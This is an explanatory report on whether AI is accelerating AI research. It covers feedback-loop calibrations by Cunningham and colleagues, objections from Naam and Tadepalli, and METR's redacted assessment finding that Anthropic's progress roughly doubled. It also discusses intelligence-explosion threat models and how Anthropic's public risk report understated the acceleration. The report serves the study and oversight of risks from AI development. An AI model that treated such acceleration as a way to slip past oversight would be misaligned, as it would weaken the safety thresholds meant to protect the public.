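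Money may also limit a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better mainly at optimising algorithms. Customers pay for useful work, so revenue may grow too slowly to buy the chips the next cycle needs. Investors could cover the gap as long as they expected broader abilities to follow.

Todd suggests that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview may have been largest on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. If progress were accelerating only on narrow tasks, scores on automatically graded tests would rise faster with each model, while people judging finished work in other fields would see improvement at the old rate. The same difference could appear within AI research if agents kept speeding up training code but experienced researchers still rejected their answers to open questions.

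## Estimating the strength of the feedback loop

Limits on compute, data and human judgement may leave the cycle too weak to accelerate by itself, depending on how large its elasticities are now. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate these elasticities from what companies and researchers had published.

### Splitting the loop into three factors

The condition E > 1 includes φ, the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is hard to measure separately. Cunningham and colleagues get around this by assuming that people, AI researchers and experiments all combine into research effort, and that a given amount of effort finds the same improvements whoever supplies it. They can then use the history of human research to predict what AI will add. The condition becomes

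φ + λ × (elasticity of effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

where λ is the elasticity of new improvements to research effort. If φ is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

G = λ/(1 − φ) × (elasticity of effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, which analysts can estimate from two growth rates without knowing λ or φ.

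G and E reach 1 together, because E − 1 = (1 − φ) × (G − 1). In the earlier example, with φ at 0.5 and a core loop of 0.3, E is 0.8 and G is 0.6. G is easier to interpret because it is the strength of the core loop as a fraction of the strength needed to reach the threshold. At a G of 0.6, the core loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach it.

A loop below the threshold still makes progress faster. Each gain leads to a further gain G times as large, so the total is 1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G) times the initial gain. If outside inputs grow at steady rates and the elasticities don't change, AI progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − G) times the pace it would have without the feedback. This is 1.25 times the pace if G = 0.2 and twice the pace if G = 0.5.

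### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 (ln 3 / ln 3). They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, following Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and that staff and experimental compute also grow about threefold a year. They leave out research inference compute because nobody knows its share of spending, which they think is still small.

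They use 6.5 ECI points per log unit as the elasticity of capability to efficiency. This is the slope they get when they compare models' ECI scores with the natural logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and doubling efficiency adds the same if better algorithms work like extra compute.

The elasticity of research effort to capability is the least known, so they solve for the value that makes G equal to 1:

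1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 17% (0.154 in natural log terms). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 17% more productive.

To see what AI has added in practice, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't shown a clear uplift for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported an uplift of 4. Spread over 16 points, that is

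ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. G is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. The uplift would have had to reach almost 12 over those 16 points, instead of 4.

This comparison is inexact because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the rise per point would be 7%. In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

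For capability to accelerate along with efficiency, the 6.5 must not fall much as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues think it is roughly constant.

### Changing the growth of efficiency

The table repeats the calculation for four estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming in each case that research effort triples every year. The results are this report's own calculations, not figures from their paper.

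| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | G if uplift is 2 | G if uplift is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining, large runs) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, the conclusion reverses because the required rise falls to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. But if the uplift is 2, the observed rise is only about 4%, which is less than the required rise in every row.

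The tenfold figure also has to fit the measured pace of AI progress. The best ECI score has risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024. At 6.5 points per log unit, the product of efficiency and training compute must have grown by a factor of exp(15.5/6.5), or about 11, each year. If efficiency alone grew tenfold, training compute barely grew. That is possible, since Epoch AI thinks capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, but it doesn't fit the longer trend of 4.5-fold growth a year.

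If efficiency instead grew tenfold and training compute grew 4.5-fold, a rise of 15.5 points a year implies a slope of only 4.1 points per log unit. The required rise in effort goes back up to 12% per point, and G is 0.74 with an uplift of 4. An analyst who raises one number in the formula therefore often has to lower another.

A slope of 6.5 may be too high simply because newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms. Unless a regression across models controls for release date, its estimate of the effect of compute will include some of the effect of better algorithms.

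Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute for coding agents suggests research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year recently. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort grew fivefold, the return would be 1.4 and G would be 0.8, even with an uplift of 4. The evidence for a loop above the threshold therefore depends on several favourable assumptions all being true, though none is impossible.

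### From human uplift to research effort

The uplift of 4 describes how much more people produce, but research also requires experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output rises less than the uplift on human tasks, because human labour is only one input. Their 9% figure doesn't correct for this.

One correction is to raise the uplift to the power of labour's weight in research. Redwood Research uses 0.55 for this weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, which would give a weight of about one third under the cost-share rule.

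| Weight of labour | Rise in effort per ECI point, uplift of 4 | G | Rise in effort per ECI point, uplift of 2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 8.7% | 0.56 | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 4.8% | 0.31 | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| 1/3 | 2.9% | 0.19 | 1.4% | 0.09 |

These figures are also simple arithmetic, and they assume a return to research of 1. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the return would be 2.1, but with a labour weight of 0.55 and an uplift of 4, G would still be only 0.65. The correction matters as much as the doubt about efficiency, and its direction is less open to dispute.

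Part of the reported uplift probably also came from running more agents on extra chips, so better models alone would have produced a smaller uplift.

The amount that companies spend on AI labour offers a check that doesn't rely on staff polls. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more capability is worth γ% more copies of the AI. If research inference takes a share S of research spending, then under the cost-share rule

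elasticity of effort to capability = γ × S

We take γ to be between 0.15 and 0.3. If γ is 0.3, the elasticity reaches 0.154 when S is 51%. If γ is 0.15, S would have to be 103%, which is impossible for a share. If S is one sixth, as in the invented budget used earlier, the elasticity is between 0.025 and 0.05, and G is between 0.16 and 0.33.

This check is imperfect too, because the values of γ come from 2023, when models were much less useful as researchers, and because a shortage of chips can make S understate what research agents contribute. But if the fourfold uplift raised effort by 9% per point, S would have to be between 29% and 58%. That seems very high for 2025 and early 2026, which is another reason to suspect that 9% is an overestimate.

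### Why the recent slope may be steeper

An average over 16 points can be below the threshold even when the latest points are above it. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The slopes are

- ln 1.5 / 10 = 0.041, or 4% per point
- ln (4/1.5) / 6 = 0.163, or 16% per point

The average is still 9%, but the recent slope slightly exceeds the required 15%. An analyst who knew only the first and last uplift would wrongly conclude that the loop was still below the threshold.

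Cunningham and colleagues think the slope is probably rising. In the cost-share formula, the elasticity is proportional to the share of spending that goes to research agents. If that share went from 0.1% to 10%, the elasticity would rise from almost zero to between 0.015 and 0.03. Nearly all of the feedback would then be recent, but G would still be only 0.1 to 0.2.

METR's survey of technical workers suggests a falling slope instead. The median answers on the value of AI were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. If the best ECI score rises by about 15 points a year, these answers imply that the value of AI rises by roughly 3% per point in the first year and 1.5% in the second. However, people outside AI companies may be slower to adapt their work to new models.

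### Other loops and the time each cycle takes

The calibration covers only algorithms that make training more efficient. Better algorithms can also make trained models cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. Those researchers may then find better training methods, which gives a second loop. Cunningham and colleagues add its strength to G:

inference loop = (a × b) / ((1 − φ₁) × (1 − φ₂ − m))

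φ₁ is the value of φ for training algorithms, and φ₂ is the value for inference algorithms. Effective inference compute is the number of chips for research agents multiplied by how efficiently they run. A 1% rise in effective inference compute raises the yearly gain in training efficiency by a% and the yearly gain in inference efficiency by m%. A 1% rise in training efficiency produces better AI, which raises the yearly gain in inference efficiency by b%.

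With invented values of 0.5 for φ₁ and φ₂, 0.1 for a and m, and 0.3 for b, the inference loop adds 0.15. That would raise a G of 0.56 to 0.71, still below the threshold of 1. If a were 0.3, the loop would add 0.45 and raise G to just above 1. METR's results on the NanoGPT contest suggest that a is currently low, because extra spending on agents soon stopped producing improvements.

The calibration also leaves out the feedback loops through revenue that Davidson and colleagues model, so the whole system could accelerate even if G is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating those loops as future work.

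Even if we knew reliably that G was above 1, we would not know how quickly progress would speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that progress can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop, rapidly approaches zero. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency rises about a thousandfold in a year, and growth is much faster than exponential. But efficiency is still finite at every date, because only four cycles fit into each year.

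Equations such as the Jones model assume that each improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, a company has to test a new algorithm and train a model with it before the model can do research. The essay concludes that the most extreme explosions are harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. This is a good reason to distrust the dates such models produce, but it would not be very reassuring if each cycle still brought an enormous gain.

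### Earlier estimates

Before 2026, researchers mostly estimated the return to research and assumed how research effort responds to AI capability. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil and colleagues collected records of how software improved and how much work went into it, then fitted the Jones model to them. The table gives their single estimate for computer chess and their 90% intervals for the other fields. Its last column adds a calculation of what each return would imply if it also applied to AI research and capability still rose by 6.5 points per log unit of efficiency.

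| Field | Return to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 19% to 6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 34% to 4% |
| SAT solvers | 1.28 to 6.90 | 12% to 2% |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 | 63% to 5% |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best use of limited resources when all relationships are straight lines. It is far from obvious that either resembles language model development, and the intervals are very wide even within each field.

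The paper finds that dividing one growth rate by another probably overstates the return substantially for chess, which has the best data. Cunningham and colleagues use the same method to get their return of 1. If AI research had the chess return of 0.825 instead, G would fall from 0.56 to 0.46.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the same work more optimistically. It puts the typical return across software fields at about 1.25, but allows for a roughly tenfold range of uncertainty in a parameter it calculates from that figure. A return of 1.25 would lower the required rise in effort to 12% per point and raise G to 0.70.

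In Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider the case where AI does all of the research. If small experiments are informative enough, research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency. The last two factors in G then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research exceeds 1. The estimated return is below 1 for chess and above 1 for SAT solvers, while the intervals for the other three fields include values above and below 1.

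AI supplies only part of research effort today, so a more capable model raises total effort by less than it would under full automation. This is why Cunningham and colleagues, using a return of 1, find the loop too weak to sustain acceleration, even though a return slightly above 1 can support a forecast of an explosion. Their calibration is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration now, but it gives little reason to rule one out after full automation.

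In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) simulated the speed and size of such an explosion under many combinations of assumptions, with the return to research as one of the uncertain inputs. Simulations like this can show which assumptions matter, but they can't supply the missing measurement of how much more research a better model does.

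### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

In September, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a G of between 0.1 and 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' paper as its model, but his estimate is much lower than their G of 0.56.

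Correcting for labour's weight in research is enough to produce a gap this large. With a weight of one third, an uplift of 4 gives a G of 0.19 and an uplift of 2 gives 0.09. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if human labour is a small part of research effort and efficiency only triples each year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same corrections give a G of 0.2 to 0.4, and the loop would have to be two and a half to five times stronger to reach a G of 1.

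*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, summarises the rest of his case. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. A loop below the threshold would need ever more resources to keep up the pace, but companies might also spend more because each extra chip has become more valuable to them.

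Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, challenges the idea that a company could make up for weak feedback by running enormous numbers of agents. He finds that parallel agents get through many problems faster, but that on harder problems the gains diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, the formula for AI labour greatly overestimates the work extra copies do, because it assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much. But he extrapolates to a billion agents from experiments with far fewer. His evidence also comes from copies of today's models, so it is weaker evidence of how much research a better model would add.

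The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a conclusion similar to Naam's. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had become more expensive, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This supports a φ below 1, but the return to research can still exceed 1 when ideas get harder to find. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, the return is 1.4.

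Naam's critics have mostly disputed his conclusion, not his arithmetic. The most serious challenge came from METR, which later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that most of the acceleration was due to AI. A steady loop with a G of 0.2 would eventually make progress only 1.25 times as fast, so it couldn't explain most of a doubling. A one-off jump in AI's usefulness could explain it, even with a weak loop. Some sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* instead attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

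The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the feedback to strengthen suddenly. In an argument that Noahpinion quotes, he points to mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By his account, they have now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar because it offers many easy gains to anyone persistent enough to look for them. If so, a few more ECI points could raise research effort far more than the last 16 did, and both Naam's estimate and the 9% average would soon be out of date. But a program can check a formal proof with little computing, while testing a new training method takes time on scarce chips. Easy gains also eventually run out.

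## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues, Naam and their critics all had to estimate the loop's strength from public figures, which are often for the wrong year or include people who do no research. METR had better data on one company, Anthropic, whose internal records its staff studied from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

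### What METR could see

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was about to stop it. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received:

| Subject | Data |
|---|---|
| Pace | Benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them |
| Algorithms | Past efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and gains in hardware use, inference and data efficiency |
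| Outside inputs | Headcount, training compute in several areas, spending on AI agents over time |
| AI's contribution | Staff surveys by team, counts of code, internal documents on autonomous research |

METR also learned which employees Anthropic credits with particular advances, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the topics beforehand and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide data.

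Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment much better informed, but it also means that the company under review did some of the analysis. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though the companies give it free access to their models.

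Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind them.

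### Nearly twice the old pace

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old pace (18 to 34 months across the interval).

METR's overall conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement on which METR's team did not fully agree, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, attributes the estimate to most of the METR staff on the project.

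Before the assessment, METR would have found a clear acceleration surprising. Progress depends heavily on growth in compute, and research has diminishing returns, so an acceleration would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR changed its mind after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence that the data were persuasive, although outsiders can't tell which data changed its mind.

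The choice of reference period also affects the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison of the past year with the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. That period may include the slower months before the field sped up in April 2024. If Anthropic moved at half speed for the first six months and at full speed for the next 18, it made 21 months' worth of full-speed progress in those two years. Matching that progress in one year would be a speed-up of 1.75, not 2.

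METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low for other reasons. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, for example, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still an acceleration.

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. It is less certain about work with vaguer goals, and the AECI may overstate improvement because it focuses on checkable tasks. But METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The index could therefore overstate or understate progress, and METR doesn't claim to know which.

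### Why training compute is an unlikely cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It could be more certain about this than about anything else in its assessment because simple arithmetic supports the conclusion.

Redwood Research assumes that growth in training compute supplies a third of AI progress in general and better algorithms the other two thirds. If Anthropic's progress used to split the same way, compute alone could raise the pace to 1.9 times its old level only if compute's contribution rose from 0.33 to 1.23, a factor of 3.7. A company that had tripled its training compute every year would have to start multiplying it by about 58 (3^3.7) each year. Even half of the acceleration would require 13-fold growth a year. METR had Anthropic's compute records, and a change this large would be hard to miss in them.

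This rules out only one use of chips. Anthropic could still have run many more experiments or research agents, or trained on better data, any of which would show up as an improvement in algorithms.

### Staff, data and breakthroughs

If training compute grew as before, algorithmic research must have sped up about 2.35 times to bring the overall pace to 1.9 times its earlier rate. Hiring alone is unlikely to explain this. Assuming Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour and no additional chips, Anthropic would have needed 4.7 times as many researchers as its old hiring trend would have given it, and even more if some of them duplicated each other's work.

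A few exceptional researchers could have had a large effect without changing the headcount much. METR could check this because it knew which employees Anthropic credited with its advances. It could also check the history of algorithmic efficiency for signs of a sudden discovery, and the figures on data efficiency for signs of better training material.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present acceleration. The public therefore can't tell how much weight METR gave to each of staff, data and breakthroughs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full report.

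METR concluded that other causes probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. If the pace stayed near 1.9 times the old pace throughout, the other causes must have weakened as AI's contribution grew. For example, if AI supplied 30% of the extra pace at first and 80% a year later, its contribution would have risen from 0.27 to 0.72 times the old pace, while the contribution of everything else would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.18.

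Such a change is plausible. A new training method may bring easy gains that run out within a year, and by then AI may have become useful enough to replace them. But growth from the old source would have to fade about as fast as growth from AI appears. If the original causes are still driving growth, AI's share is smaller than METR thinks.

### What "80% due to AI" means

Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but says the figure is very uncertain. NewsBreak describes METR's view that AI was the cause as a guess. METR seems to have based this view on ruling out training compute as the cause, on the interviews and surveys, and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

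The figure is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. People and chips still produced most of the progress Anthropic would have made at its old pace.

There are two reasonable ways to turn the share into a pace. The additive method takes 80% of the increase. The pace rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The multiplicative method treats the causes as factors that multiply each other and takes 80% of the logarithm of the speed-up:

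1.9^0.8 = 1.67

The two methods give similar answers here but differ more when the speed-up is larger. Assuming AI is the only cause of acceleration, the table gives the pace for METR's estimate and for both ends of its statistical interval and its wider range.

| Total speed-up | 80% due to AI, additive | 80% due to AI, multiplicative | 50% due to AI, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
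| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.00 |

The choice of method matters far less than the uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it. In the table, AI alone would raise the pace to between 1.15 and 2.6 times the old one.

All of these figures compare Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, when it was already using some AI. If AI had made the past pace 1.1 times what it would have been without AI, a further 1.7-fold gain would make today's pace about 1.9 times the pace without AI. People who say AI has "doubled" progress at Anthropic may be comparing today's pace with either the past pace or the pace without AI.

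### The twelvefold self-reports

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model claimed an uplift of about 12, which The Indian Express says is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and because a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the whole company. It said the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but such evidence would be consistent with a wide range of speed-ups.

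By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 12 would make AI progress about 3 times as fast as without AI. An uplift of 6, which the earlier polls imply, would make it 2.1 times as fast. An uplift of less than 4 is enough to produce the 1.67 or 1.72 that METR's share implies. On this calculation, the staff exaggerate the uplift by a factor of about three.

Cotra reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by also accounting for easy ideas running out. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to sustain the new pace. She estimates that the required uplift reaches roughly 10 after several months, which is very uncertain but close to the 12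 that the staff report.

A simple case of the Jones model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose φ is 0, λ is 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. If a company then doubles the growth rate of efficiency, it at first needs twice the research effort. That requires an uplift of 2² = 4 if its number of chips doesn't grow any faster than before.

After six months at the new pace, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as on the old path, and improvements are correspondingly harder to find. The company now needs 3.5 times the old effort and an uplift of 12. After a year, it needs an uplift of 36.

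Cotra's argument therefore makes the polls more believable, but it also makes the acceleration harder to sustain. An uplift of 12 might be enough to double the pace today but not in six months. If AI had been the only cause since October 2025, the uplift in this example would have to be 36 by now, far more than the staff claim. METR's view that other causes dominated at first would help explain why a smaller uplift has been enough.

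### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute for testing research ideas is responsible for more than half of what happened. His essay came out on 28 November. He uses Redwood Research's production function, in which labour includes both people and AI:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

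He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. Under the equation, the progress from one more unit of R&D compute is proportional to (labour / R&D compute)^0.55. If AI doubles effective labour, each additional chip therefore adds about 1.5 times (2^0.55) as much progress as before. If chip prices and the value of progress don't change, it is worth buying more chips until compute has doubled too.

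Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%. The following example gives a similar result, assuming that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and that the uplift to labour and the increase in R&D compute above its old trend are both 2.35.

| Change | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI uplift only | 1.60 times as fast | 1.40 times as fast |
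| More R&D compute only | 1.47 times as fast | 1.31 times as fast |
| Both | 2.35 times as fast | 1.90 times as fast |

Together, the two changes fully account for the measured speed-up of 1.9, with an uplift of only 2.35. AI alone would have raised the pace by 0.40, or 44% of the total 0.90 increase.

Another way to divide the credit in this example is to suppose the company kept its additional chips but lost its AI. The pace would then fall from 1.90 to 1.31, a drop of 0.59, or 65% of the increase. The two shares differ because AI and chips make each other more useful, so part of the acceleration exists only because the company has both. Even the larger share is below METR's 80%.

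Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation, but it seems to depend on how much labour matters. In the example, raising labour's exponent to 0.7, a value Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, increases AI's share from 44% to 61% by the first method.

Anthropic had an incentive to buy chips but may not have been able to get them. Chips are scarce, so its R&D compute could easily have grown more slowly than uplift. Growth in R&D compute explains the acceleration only if it was faster than before October 2025. METR had internal data on compute and on spending for AI agents, so it may already have accounted for some of this growth. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because so much of its evidence is redacted.

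METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought chips because better AI had made them more valuable, AI's total effect includes those chips and could reach 80%. Its direct effect excludes them and might well be less than half. Tadepalli's objection is serious when assessing self-sustaining acceleration, because only the direct effect counts towards it.

Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute. If chips for experiments supply more than half of the acceleration, limiting them would slow progress even if the AI itself kept improving. A limit would work less well if AI supplies nearly all of the acceleration, at least until the shortage of experiments became severe.

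### What Anthropic had told the public

On the same day as the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the report in August, and METR had also read a private version.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

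METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". That criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could not know how close the estimate was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

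METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can speed up research a lot without yet being able to do catastrophic harm itself.

In its May review of the previous risk report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. By November, METR thought such an acceleration was probably happening.

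Anthropic's public and private statements from these months don't form a neat series:

| Time | Document | Statement about the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Significant, but below 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above it |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
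| November | Filing for its public sale of shares | "May imminently meet" its threshold |

The estimates in the two system cards come from thezvi. They may not be a downward revision of the private figure from August, though they look like one, because "at least 1.5" is a lower limit and the documents may use different comparisons. Benzinga describes the August statement as a comparison with research without AI, while the 1.7 in the Haiku card is an earlier version of METR's 1.9, which compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace. METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer unreleased models it had included.

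Cotra concludes from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed its twofold threshold. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so METR's attribution is probably strong enough. It is less clear whether the pace is high enough, because METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly under 2, and the policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, which may be higher than METR's reference pace. A pace "around twice" the old one could be above or below the threshold. But the threshold is supposed to give early warning, so a roughly even chance that Anthropic has crossed it is a good reason to act as if it had.

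### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that if Anthropic revealed exactly what is driving the speed-up, other developers could use the information as a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thinks the company made the right decision and says the company is still weighing the arguments.

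This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one to withhold totals and ratios. If Anthropic said, for example, that its experimental compute had grown twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, a competitor would learn little about how to train a better model. Readers could use that number to test Tadepalli's objection. Some totals may still be sensitive, since they could reveal how Anthropic divides its chips between different kinds of training.

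Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in the report's conclusions. It is unclear which conclusions would have helped it, since investors may like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast but dislike hearing that it has crossed a safety threshold. The larger problem is that Anthropic, the company being assessed, chose which evidence the public would see.

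METR doesn't claim that its report solves this problem. It writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to combine it. In the German translation, METR also admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Brinsa writes more sharply that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". thezvi would like less redaction but accepts it as a condition of getting any report, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

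McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its threshold. That analysis could fill some of the gaps if it included the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and agents. Another estimate of the overall speed-up would add much less, because METR already based its estimate on Anthropic's own scores.

### Whether the pace is still rising

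METR's main result compares the average pace in one period with that in another, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising during the later period. A pace that jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there would give the same average as one that rose steadily from 1.3 to 2.5, but progress would still be accelerating only in the second case.

The unreleased models offer a hint. Suppose the estimate of 1.7 covered the first nine months after October 2025, and the estimate of 1.9 covered all 12. The pace in the last three months must then have been about 2.5 times the old one:

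(12 × 1.9 − 9 × 1.7) / 3 = 2.5

If progress had continued at 1.7, adding the newer models would have left the estimate nearly unchanged. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further. But 1.7 and 1.9 are both well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so one or two lucky scores could explain the difference.

Self-reported uplift doubled within a few months, which also suggests acceleration. If the increase was real, Redwood Research's formula implies that it would raise the pace of AI progress by about 40%, though much of that speedup would not yet be visible in finished models. But these self-reports come from the same informal polls that METR gave little weight to.

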